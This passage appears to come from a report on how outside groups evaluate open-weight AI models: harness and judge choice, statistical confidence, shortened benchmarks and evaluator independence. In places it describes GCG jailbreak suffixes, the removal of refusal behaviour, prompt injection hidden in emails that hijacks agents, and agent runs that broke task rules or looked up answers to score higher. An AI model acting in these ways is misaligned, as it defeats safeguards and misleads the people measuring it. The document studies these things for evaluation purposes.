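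The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because the first mostly cites unusually wide gaps, while the second reports typical results from task sets too small to detect differences of a few points. An evaluator probably doesn't need to worry about every change of harness. The serious risk is running a model without the particular tools or message format it depends on, which is more likely with a new open-weight model that few people have set up before.

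### Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and original code

Most outsiders choose between a benchmark's original code and a general harness that runs many benchmarks. Besides Inspect, a common harness is lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI.

| Tool | Comparability | GPU needs | Labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | Closest to the first published scores, if it still runs | Depends on the benchmark; often none if the model is behind an API | A separate installation for each benchmark |
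| Inspect | Good between models tested in the same port (a rewritten version of a benchmark); less certain against the original | None with an API, a full server when self-hosting | Low if someone has already ported the benchmark, weeks if not |
| lm-evaluation-harness | Good if the version, template and answer filter all match | Local weights for many tasks that compare the probabilities of fixed answers | Low for standard tasks, but the defaults need checking |

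A benchmark's original code becomes harder to use over time. According to Epoch AI, people no longer use GPQA's original code to run the benchmark. Lee and Brumley describe older security benchmarks that are hard to rebuild because the software they depend on has changed. To avoid this, they fixed every dependency of ExploitBench to a particular date. This takes a lot of disk space, about 80 GB for each of the 41 test environments and up to 3.3 TB in total. An evaluator can run all of them without owning a GPU, but not on an ordinary laptop.

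A port moves this work to the people who write it. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain Inspect Evals, require a new port to score within 5% of the reference on part of the test. Larger gaps are fairly common, often because the benchmark's developers didn't publish the temperature or the exact endpoint. The volunteers then have to investigate, and to repeat the manual tests whenever the port changes. Everyone else gets a working test with little work but inherits any mistake the volunteers missed, which Abbas and colleagues list among the risks of a shared collection.

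Mistakes in a popular harness can be large. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on a thousand mathematics problems with lm-evaluation-harness, which can extract answers with a strict or a flexible filter. The strict filter rejected 617 answers, often because the model had written a dollar sign before the number, and 336 of those were correct. Switching to the flexible filter raised the score on the same outputs from 23.2% to 56.6%.

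Safety tests have the same problem. In lm-evaluation-harness, the code for BBQ, a test of social bias, assumes that "unknown" answers appear at particular positions in a list. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) reports that this code misclassified more than 8,000 answers, without warning, when run on a dataset with a different layout.

Rewriting a test doesn't always distort its results. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared scores from its own harness with 18 scores published by other groups and found a median difference of about two points. Two programming tests differed by about 13 points because the original scripts generated or cleaned up the answers differently. A small median difference therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular test is right.

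Some toolkits keep part of the original code. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers more than 20 safety benchmarks and works with either an API or local weights. It includes the official scoring scripts for benchmarks such as HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and offers ProGuard, a judge model trained for safety, as a substitute. Its tools for examining a model's internals need local weights.

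### Changing the judge model

Changing the scorer is the easiest substitution to make and one of the hardest to notice. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scorers to the same responses from two Llama models. They attacked the models with GCG, which adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. One of the researchers labeled all 1,040 responses and judged 48 attacks successful.

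| Scorer | Successes missed (of 48) | Responses wrongly counted | Reported success rate | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.21 |

The success rate is 4.6% according to the human labels and 5.6% according to OpenAI Moderation. The two rates are close only because OpenAI Moderation's false alarms offset the successes it missed. It flagged only 13 of the 48 real successes, and many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs.

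Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)
        ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Evaluators who report only raw agreement can make a weak judge look reliable. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 97.4% of responses, but nearly all the responses were harmless, so a scorer that flagged the same number at random would agree on about 92.5%. The classifier's kappa is therefore (0.974 − 0.925) ÷ (1 − 0.925), or 0.65.

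The choice of scorer also affected which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged more attacks as successful on Llama 2 than on Llama 3 (4.4% and 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation flagged fewer (3.5% and 7.7%). The human labels showed little difference between the models. The cutoff for success also mattered. Using a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, but 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

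A benchmark's designated scorer may not be the most accurate one. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the refusal-phrase search came from the work that introduced AdvBench. That search counted 68 successes instead of 48. A GPT-4o judge given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. However, one person assigned those labels, and another annotator might have judged some cases differently.

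A bad judge matters less when the effect is large. Wan and colleagues also disabled, in both models, the internal pattern that produces refusals. This was more effective than GCG according to all eight scorers, by 58 to 91 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to know whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive tampering could probably use any of these scorers.

When safety judges disagree, their instructions may matter more than the use of a cheaper model. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, had seven safety judges score about 563,000 responses. Overall agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.23. The two judges that agreed least (0.033) used the StrongREJECT rubric and a general safety prompt, both on the same inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The SorryBench and AILuminate judges ran on different models but had a kappa of 0.668. In this study, at least,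 moving a rubric to a cheaper model could change the results less than switching rubrics on the same model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse performance, with four safety judges doing little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. But people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore reflects how judges do on difficult cases and overstates their error rate on ordinary ones. The most useful finding is that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding judges isn't a substitute for human labels.

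Cheaper judges do much better on narrow questions. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2025) used checklists to compare long professional documents with expert-written references. Scores from the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on individual items with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. It is easier to judge whether a document names the correct statute than whether an answer is harmful. Safety evaluators could use this method by breaking "harmful" into specific questions, though these results don't show how well that would work.

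### Comparability and convenience

Reference setups matter most when people want to compare results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of state institutes, recommends always scoring different models in the same way, but is more flexible about how the models produce their answers. A capability test may need a different prompt for each model, because a poor prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a good one.

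Requiring the full reference setup would exclude many third-party evaluators. The guidance notes that they often have few resources, but leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of a test count as good practice. It also doesn't cover agent tests or attempts to break safeguards, where the setup matters most.

Like a hosted API, a convenient setup can also be closer to real use. Someone who uses gpt-oss in an ordinary coding tool may get a score closer to the leaderboard's 26% than to OpenAI's 62.4%. But the lower score would be a poor basis for judging whether the model is dangerous, because an attacker could fix the tools as Mavrin did.

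Using different ports of a benchmark can also help evaluators catch errors. If everyone used the same port, they would all repeat its mistakes, and nobody would see a conflicting result that might lead them to look for the cause.

### What to disclose and what to check

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft standard, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Until they do, an evaluator who uses substitutes should list them. A useful report covers:

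- the exact weights, their precision, and the inference engine with its version, or the API provider and dates;
- the chat template, system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and token limits;
- the harness and its version, every change from the original, and the limit on turns or tokens;
- the items tested and any the evaluator dropped;
- the scorer's model version, prompt and cutoff, and how many verdicts a person checked.

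*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends reporting statistical uncertainty and any relationship with the developer. It recommends withholding details that would help attackers, such as working jailbreaks. Withholding them limits how far outsiders can check some safety results, including CAISI's, whose questions for testing cyber and biology safeguards are private.

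Good disclosure can be very short. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies the StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-4o-mini and gives the model's name, the exact version of the code and the cutoff, so anyone can repeat the scoring. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* collects such details for published evaluations and marks any that are missing.

A few inexpensive checks would have caught most of the large errors described above.

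- **Reproduce a published score.** If GLM-5.2 writes 10,000 tokens per question, all of GPQA-Diamond costs about $9 at its launch price.
- **Read the answers the scorer rejected.** More than half of the answers that the strict mathematics filter threw out were correct, so reading ten would almost certainly have exposed the problem.
- **Search the logs for failed tool calls.** The 860 calls to apply_patch were the main clue to the low gpt-oss score.
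- **Run the same setup twice.** *What Does a Harness Buy?* calls this the cheapest control available, and most comparisons of harnesses leave it out.
- **Score the saved answers again with another judge.** This needs no new output from the tested model. The researchers behind *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) did it with four judges, and the success rates changed but the direction of the effect didn't.

Rescoring also shows where human review is most useful. In the GCG experiment, all eight of Wan and colleagues' scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes, so a person could have found most of the successes by reading about a tenth of the responses.

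## What a small budget does to statistical confidence

Even with a careful setup, an evaluator who can afford only a few attempts gets an uncertain answer, because a small sample of a model's behavior can differ a lot from its behavior over thousands of attempts.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model complies with a proportion p of n harmful requests. The standard error estimates how far p is likely to be from the rate over an unlimited number of similar requests:

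```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )
95% interval ≈ p ± 1.96 × standard error
```

Across many large samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate. If a model complies with 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the standard error is 1.7 points and the interval runs from 6.7% to 13.3%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. CAISI does this. It reported a score of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error of 2.0 points, and the formula gives the same standard error.

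Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen margin:

```
attempts = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²
```

Estimating a 10% rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes 138 attempts. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 550.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they aren't. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all the questions as independent and 1.62 points after allowing for the grouping by problem. Safety evaluators face the same issue when they put each of 30 harmful requests into ten jailbreak templates. They pay to run 300 prompts but may not get much more information than 30 would give.

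Evaluators can compare two models more precisely, without adding questions, by testing both on the same ones. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% on CAISI's GPQA-Diamond test, 4.1 points above GLM-5.2. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But models tend to miss the same questions, and subtracting their scores question by question removes much of that shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' answers, the margin falls to about 3.5 points, and the gap is less likely to be due to chance. This calculation requires the result for every question, so an outsider who has only the two totals can't do it.

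Comparing many models creates false alarms. Ten models make 45 pairs, and with the usual 5% threshold, about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this and calculates how many items a planned comparison needs.

### Kimi K3's one success in ten

In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

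If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the simple formula gives a 95% interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact method excludes true success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. At a true rate of 0.3%, one or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about 2.5% of the time. At 45%, one success or none would be equally unlikely. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

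An attacker can usually try more than once. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 3% at the bottom of that interval and over 99% at the top. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how reliable Kimi K3 would be as an attacker.

The result does show that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, because one success is enough for that. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They note that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

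One closed model completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and another in seven. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.02 for Kimi K3 compared with the first and second model, so the first difference is borderline. Average progress is more informative because it also counts the steps completed in failed attempts, which helps an evaluator who can't afford many attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, although the institutes published these averages without confidence intervals.

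Measuring the success rate to within about 5 percentage points would take 140 attempts and up to 14 billion tokens. If nearly all of those were input tokens, they would cost between $3,600 and $19,600 at GLM-5.2's launch prices, depending on the cache discount. Kimi K3's prices may differ.

### When a test finds nothing

An evaluator who sees no harmful behavior still can't say that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

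```
highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n
```

If an evaluator sees no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, based on a one-sided confidence limit. The two-sided method used for Kimi K3's network attack would give a limit of 3.6%.

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 included two scenarios in which the model never leaked information or caused a death. With 100 runs of each scenario on each service, a true rate of 3% remains possible, which would mean 30,000 cases in a million such situations.

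The table shows the cost of lowering the limit at GLM-5.2's launch prices. The figures are based on 2,000 output tokens per short answer and about $5.20 per agent attempt, as in the earlier examples, and exclude the cost of judging.

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible rate | Cost with short answers | Cost with agent attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | $0.09 | $52 |
| 100 | 3% | $0.88 | $520 |
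| 300 | 1% | $2.64 | $1,560 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $26 | $15,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $264 | $156,000 |

(The first row uses the exact calculation because the rule of three is too rough for ten trials.)

A small group can afford to run enough tests to show that a model rarely gives harmful short answers. Testing an agent over hundreds of turns costs more, so the group usually can't afford enough runs to show that harmful behavior is rare there, even with a cheap open-weight model.

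Capability tests need the same caution. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, on none of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar bugs. The most capable models averaged 20 of 41, so there is little doubt that Kimi K3 performed worse than they did. The result is much weaker evidence that it can never write such an exploit.

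The rule of three also applies only to the kind of trial the evaluator ran. CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack an agent running GLM-5.2. None of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried ever worked. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. More trials with the public attacks would have lowered the upper limit on their success rate without showing how the model handles a better attack.

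### Variation between runs

A model can also get different results when it repeats the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 agent attempts. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

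Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation between runs. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task. Temperature zero also changed what the test measured, lowering DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

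Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs of the benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, given typical variation:

| Difference in score | Runs per agent |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

One run is enough to detect a large gap between two models, but many neighboring models on a leaderboard differ by only a few points.

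Averages can also hide unstable behavior on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a self-hosted GLM-5.1 with identical settings. The overall score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but results on 16 of the 32 test points varied between pass and fail. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others. An agent that fails a dangerous task in an evaluator's only run may therefore succeed in another.

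Alongside the average success rate, evaluators sometimes report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. In its own training harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems in an average attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Pass@k is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker can keep trying, and pass^k to whether a safeguard holds every time.

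In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and open-weight model 52 times each on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Scores typically varied more between identical runs of one pairing than average scores did between pairings. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

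Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on how to use the data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. If every run had the same 3.2% chance of breaking the rules, an evaluator doing three runs would miss the problem about 91% of the time. The evaluator would need about 92 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another on the same model, so 92 runs would cost about $7 with the first agent and $171 with the second.

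### What eight repeats buy

Most evaluators can't repeat expensive tests this often. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran most configurations in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* only once, and they write that high costs kept them from statistically validating most of the results. They also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because testing it would have cost about $20,000.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that a statistically credible version of the leaderboard, with everything run eight times, would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000. The leaderboard has since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

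Repeating each task reduces the variation between runs but not the error from having a small set of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per task reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified has 50 tasks. By Miller's formula, a score of 50% would have a margin of about 14 points with one run and 9 points with eight. Running 400 different tasks once each would take the same number of attempts as those eight runs and reduce the margin to 5 points. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so an evaluator with more money should probably add tasks before adding repeats. Repeats make more sense when there are no more tasks to add, or when the evaluator wants to know how reliably an agent does one particular thing.

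Open-weight models make repeats much more affordable. Eight runs of the 41-task agent test with GLM-5.2 would cost about $1,700 with caching.

### How shortened benchmarks work

Evaluators can also save money by running only part of a benchmark. Many ways of choosing that part use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses:

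```
chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))
```

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 12% chance if the difficulty is two units higher. Questions that a model is almost certain to get right or wrong provide little information about its ability. The information is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly, so a question with a 50% chance provides about 25 times as much as one with a 1% chance.

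Anchor items are a small set of questions chosen to represent the rest. According to the EvalEval Coalition's article, tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to reduce MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Flash-HELM saves money by giving every model a cheap test first and then testing only the leading ones thoroughly. On tests with fixed questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking.

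Agent benchmarks allow much smaller savings, because most have few tasks and each task needs a long attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. On seven benchmarks, this mid-difficulty filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the rankings well. The coalition describes the saving as 2 to 3.5 times, though the percentages work out to about 1.8 to 3.3 times. The coalition found no general way to shorten tests that involve training a model.

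Before anyone can use the filter, somebody has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to fifteen for stable results. A small group can therefore use it only if others have already published their results task by task. The filter also fails when too few tasks are of medium difficulty, as in the scientific programming test SciCode, where only four of 65 qualified.

### Why a good ranking can miss rare harm

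Ndzomga found that short versions of benchmarks predicted models' rankings much better than they predicted their scores. Across different ways of testing the methods, the best correlation with the full ranking stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The best R², which measures how well the short version predicted scores, fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability.

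A ranking is even less useful for rare harm. Two models that cause serious harm in 0.1% and 1% of tasks rank in the same order as two that cause it in 1% and 10%, but the consequences for users are very different.

The method of choosing tasks makes this worse. Suppose 5 of 500 scenarios lead a model to do something seriously harmful. An evaluator who picks 100 scenarios at random has about a one-in-three chance of missing all five. A filter that keeps only mid-difficulty tasks would remove all five if hardly any earlier model misbehaved in them, because they don't distinguish most models from one another. Ndzomga also found that the hardest tasks mainly add noise to rankings, but those are often the tasks that matter most in a test of dangerous capabilities.

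In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 difficult hacking challenges in its CTF-Archive benchmark. It used item response theory to assign the model an overall score of 32%, which is an estimate of overall ability rather than a record of observed behavior. This is a sensible way to place the model roughly below GLM-5.2, which scored 39.3%. But CAISI published no standard error for the estimate, so it isn't clear how certain the seven-point gap is.

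The imputed score also can't reveal an unusual skill, because the method assumes that a single ability determines a model's chance of solving each challenge. If DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve a few challenges that no other model could, and CAISI hadn't included them in the subset, the method would still predict that it fails them. The error would have little effect on an average score, but an evaluator looking for a rare dangerous capability could miss it.

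Shortened tests can estimate a pass rate reasonably well when good records of similar systems exist. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studied an evolving agent with a test set of about 520 tasks. Using 50 random tasks gave an average error of 4.4 percentage points, and the best selection method reduced it to 2.8. An error of that size is acceptable for detecting that a new version is much worse, but it is larger than the rate of a behavior that occurs 1% of the time.

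### Sharing the records

Many groups pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks because earlier evaluators published only a total score. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project offers a common format for detailed results and tools that convert logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect to that format. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

Shared records can save an evaluator the cost of rerunning older models for comparison. If the records include the result for each question, the evaluator can also use the more precise paired comparison, estimate how difficult each task is, and work out how many runs a new test needs. Several groups could also pool their attempts. If fourteen groups used the same setup and each ran Kimi K3 ten times on the same network, they would together have the 140 attempts needed for a 5-point margin.

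Full transcripts are even more useful, because others can rescore them or check them for errors. Kapoor and colleagues shared all of the leaderboard's logs. When they searched the logs, they found that a harness for a customer-service benchmark had been showing agents examples from the test. They had to discard the results of those runs, on which they had spent about $1,000. Ndzomga's study of shorter benchmarks was possible only because this leaderboard and Terminal-Bench published results for each agent and task.

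*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, since using a result twice halves the cost and the mid-difficulty filter can save about as much. However, reuse leaves out no tasks, and it also works for tests that involve training.

Records can't replace running a new model, or a copy that someone has modified to remove its refusals. They can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version on the day that version came out and kept the same name, so results from before and after the switch can't be pooled. Publishing test answers also risks letting agents look them up. On one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent got the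 correct answer online instead of working it out.

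## Independence from those who supply the computing

Even when evaluators share their records, someone has to pay to run each new model. Evaluators who can't afford this often rely on a grant or on free computing from a company, and the supplier may have a stake in the results.

### What independence requires

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat three things as necessary for independent evaluation:

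- the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure;
- the ability to run tests and repeat them;
- the means to continue over time, for example when a new version of the model comes out.

An evaluator can be free to publish its results without having lasting access to computing, and vice versa. Suppose a university group gets a month of free time on a GPU server and uses it to test GLM-5.2. The group can publish whatever it finds and rerun the test during that month, but it will have no server if GLM-5.3 comes out later. A company with its own servers could test every version, but if its contract lets the developer block publication, readers may see only the favorable results.

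### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard among the forum's founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

According to Adan and colleagues, the standard requires that evaluators can at least send the model open-ended queries, and ideally that they can access its internals. Evaluators also need enough time, enough computing for iterative and exploratory testing, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. An evaluator who can afford only a single planned run therefore probably doesn't meet the standard, even if nobody interferes with the run.

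SecureBio tests models for biosecurity risks and helped develop the AEF-1 standard. It describes under five headings how it meets the standard, mostly with examples of closed models before release. The last column of the table covers how each condition would apply to an open-weight model already public.

| Condition | SecureBio's practice | With a public open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access and resources | Tests a version close to the one users will get, asks for a copy without safety filters or safety training, and reports any gaps in access | The evaluator can download the weights and remove the refusals, but has to find the computing |
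| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes takes money from companies to cover costs, never on terms that depend on the results, and discloses it | The developer doesn't have to be involved, but may still offer credits |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and writes its own report, which developers see in advance | The developer has no automatic right to see the report first |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, settings, results and period of access | Others can repeat the test on the same weights |
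| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, but doesn't let developers remove unfavorable findings | Hazardous details remain a problem, trade secrets much less so |

AEF-1 also covers individuals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly owns shares in it.

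SecureBio's practice suggests that a developer can pay for an evaluation under AEF-1 as long as the developer can't influence the result. That is a reasonable compromise for a single assessment. But the standard applies to one evaluation at a time, so a group that relies on expiring credits (prepaid use of an API or cloud service) could meet every condition and still have nothing to run its tests on a month later.

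### Who controls the test and who controls the machines

Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to cover this gap. Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets resources, such as how long they last and who can renew them. Adequacy means that the resources are good enough for the test and that the test suits the place it is supposed to describe.

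The framework divides power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what the test measures and how. It includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator has this authority if it controls these resources for the funded period and a provider can't withdraw them at will. By this rule, a philanthropic grant gives the evaluator full infrastructure authority, while a company's credits give it only partial authority.

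Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Evaluator controls the design | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or partly | Sunbird AI, Uganda |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office in a joint test |
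| Extractive collaboration | No, or partly | No | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in a joint test |

Even the most independent configuration is called "constrained" because these evaluators still have limited money or labor. The labels also help show what support would be useful. For example, more GPU time would help a group that designs its own tests but can't run them, while it would do little for a group that only translates prompts for someone else's test.

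### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Ten projects tested models, while the other two reviewed a benchmark and existing studies.

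Only two projects, Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition and the South African SAfriSenti project, were highly independent. Sunbird paid for about 20 GPU-hours with a Hewlett Foundation grant. At November's median advertised price for an H100, that would cost about $78. SAfriSenti, which labeled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, had no specific funding and used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Independence can therefore be cheap when the models are small, though neither project was a safety test.

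Africans led the design of four projects, but they were only partly independent. AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura (a test of science questions and truthfulness in six African languages) all relied on resources that outsiders controlled. Lelapa AI's InkubaLM used eight A100 GPUs through free Microsoft credits. All four teams still published independently. Kenya's institute had minimal independence in one joint test and none in another. The remaining two projects had no African evaluator to assess, because no African author designed the evaluation or analyzed the results.

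Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence. They admit that this partly follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result depends on their definitions more than this admission suggests, because their coding rules define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A project in that position could not have scored higher, whatever it published.

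They also seem to have applied the rule on credits unevenly. They counted Lelapa's credits as partial infrastructure authority but AfroBench's as none, perhaps because AfroBench also used partners' infrastructure. This changes the configuration but not the level of independence, which was partial for both projects.

Few evaluators had secure resources. Of the ten projects that tested models, only two controlled their infrastructure, and none of the twelve projects documented a permanent setup with its own computing, staff and a mandate lasting several years. Because the sample is small and the projects were chosen partly for being well documented, it can't establish how common the problem is across Africa or elsewhere.

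Lack of hardware doesn't explain every case. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade GPU. African clinicians and researchers collected the images, but the University of Barcelona and its partners did all the training and analysis.

### Three joint tests by national institutes

To check whether these patterns simply reflect scarce resources in Africa, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests that national AI institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. They recorded the role of each of ten institutes in each test, which gave 29 records because the US skipped the last test. Seven records list no role because the report on the first test names only its three leaders.

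In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises without leading either. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs, so national income alone can't explain who ran the tests. Kenya did take on more of the design. In the second exercise it annotated answers in Kiswahili, and in the third, which tested agents, it also built ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides.

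Some of the models in the joint tests were open-weight. The second exercise used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for its language tests. Gemma's weights take about 54 GB at 16 bits, so they fit on one H100, which rents for about $4 an hour. Kenya could have afforded to run that model again, but there is no record of a right to repeat the evaluation. The first exercise tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which needs a full server even when compressed. Free GPU time would have removed an obstacle to repeating the first exercise, but the larger obstacle to repeating the Gemma test was probably control over the prompts and scoring.

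Adan and colleagues point out that automated scorers in the agent exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the scoring. Excluding people who could spot the errors plausibly contributed to this. The second exercise complicates the argument, because its scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of the time), even though Japan was one of the leaders.

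The joint tests are also not a fully separate check, because two of the twelve African cases are joint tests in which Kenya took part. The reports may leave out some of what the participating institutes did, and Canada may have preferred to work on translation. The records support the modest conclusion that taking part in a test, or even writing some of its tasks, doesn't guarantee the ability to run it again.

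### Four suppliers and what each could withdraw

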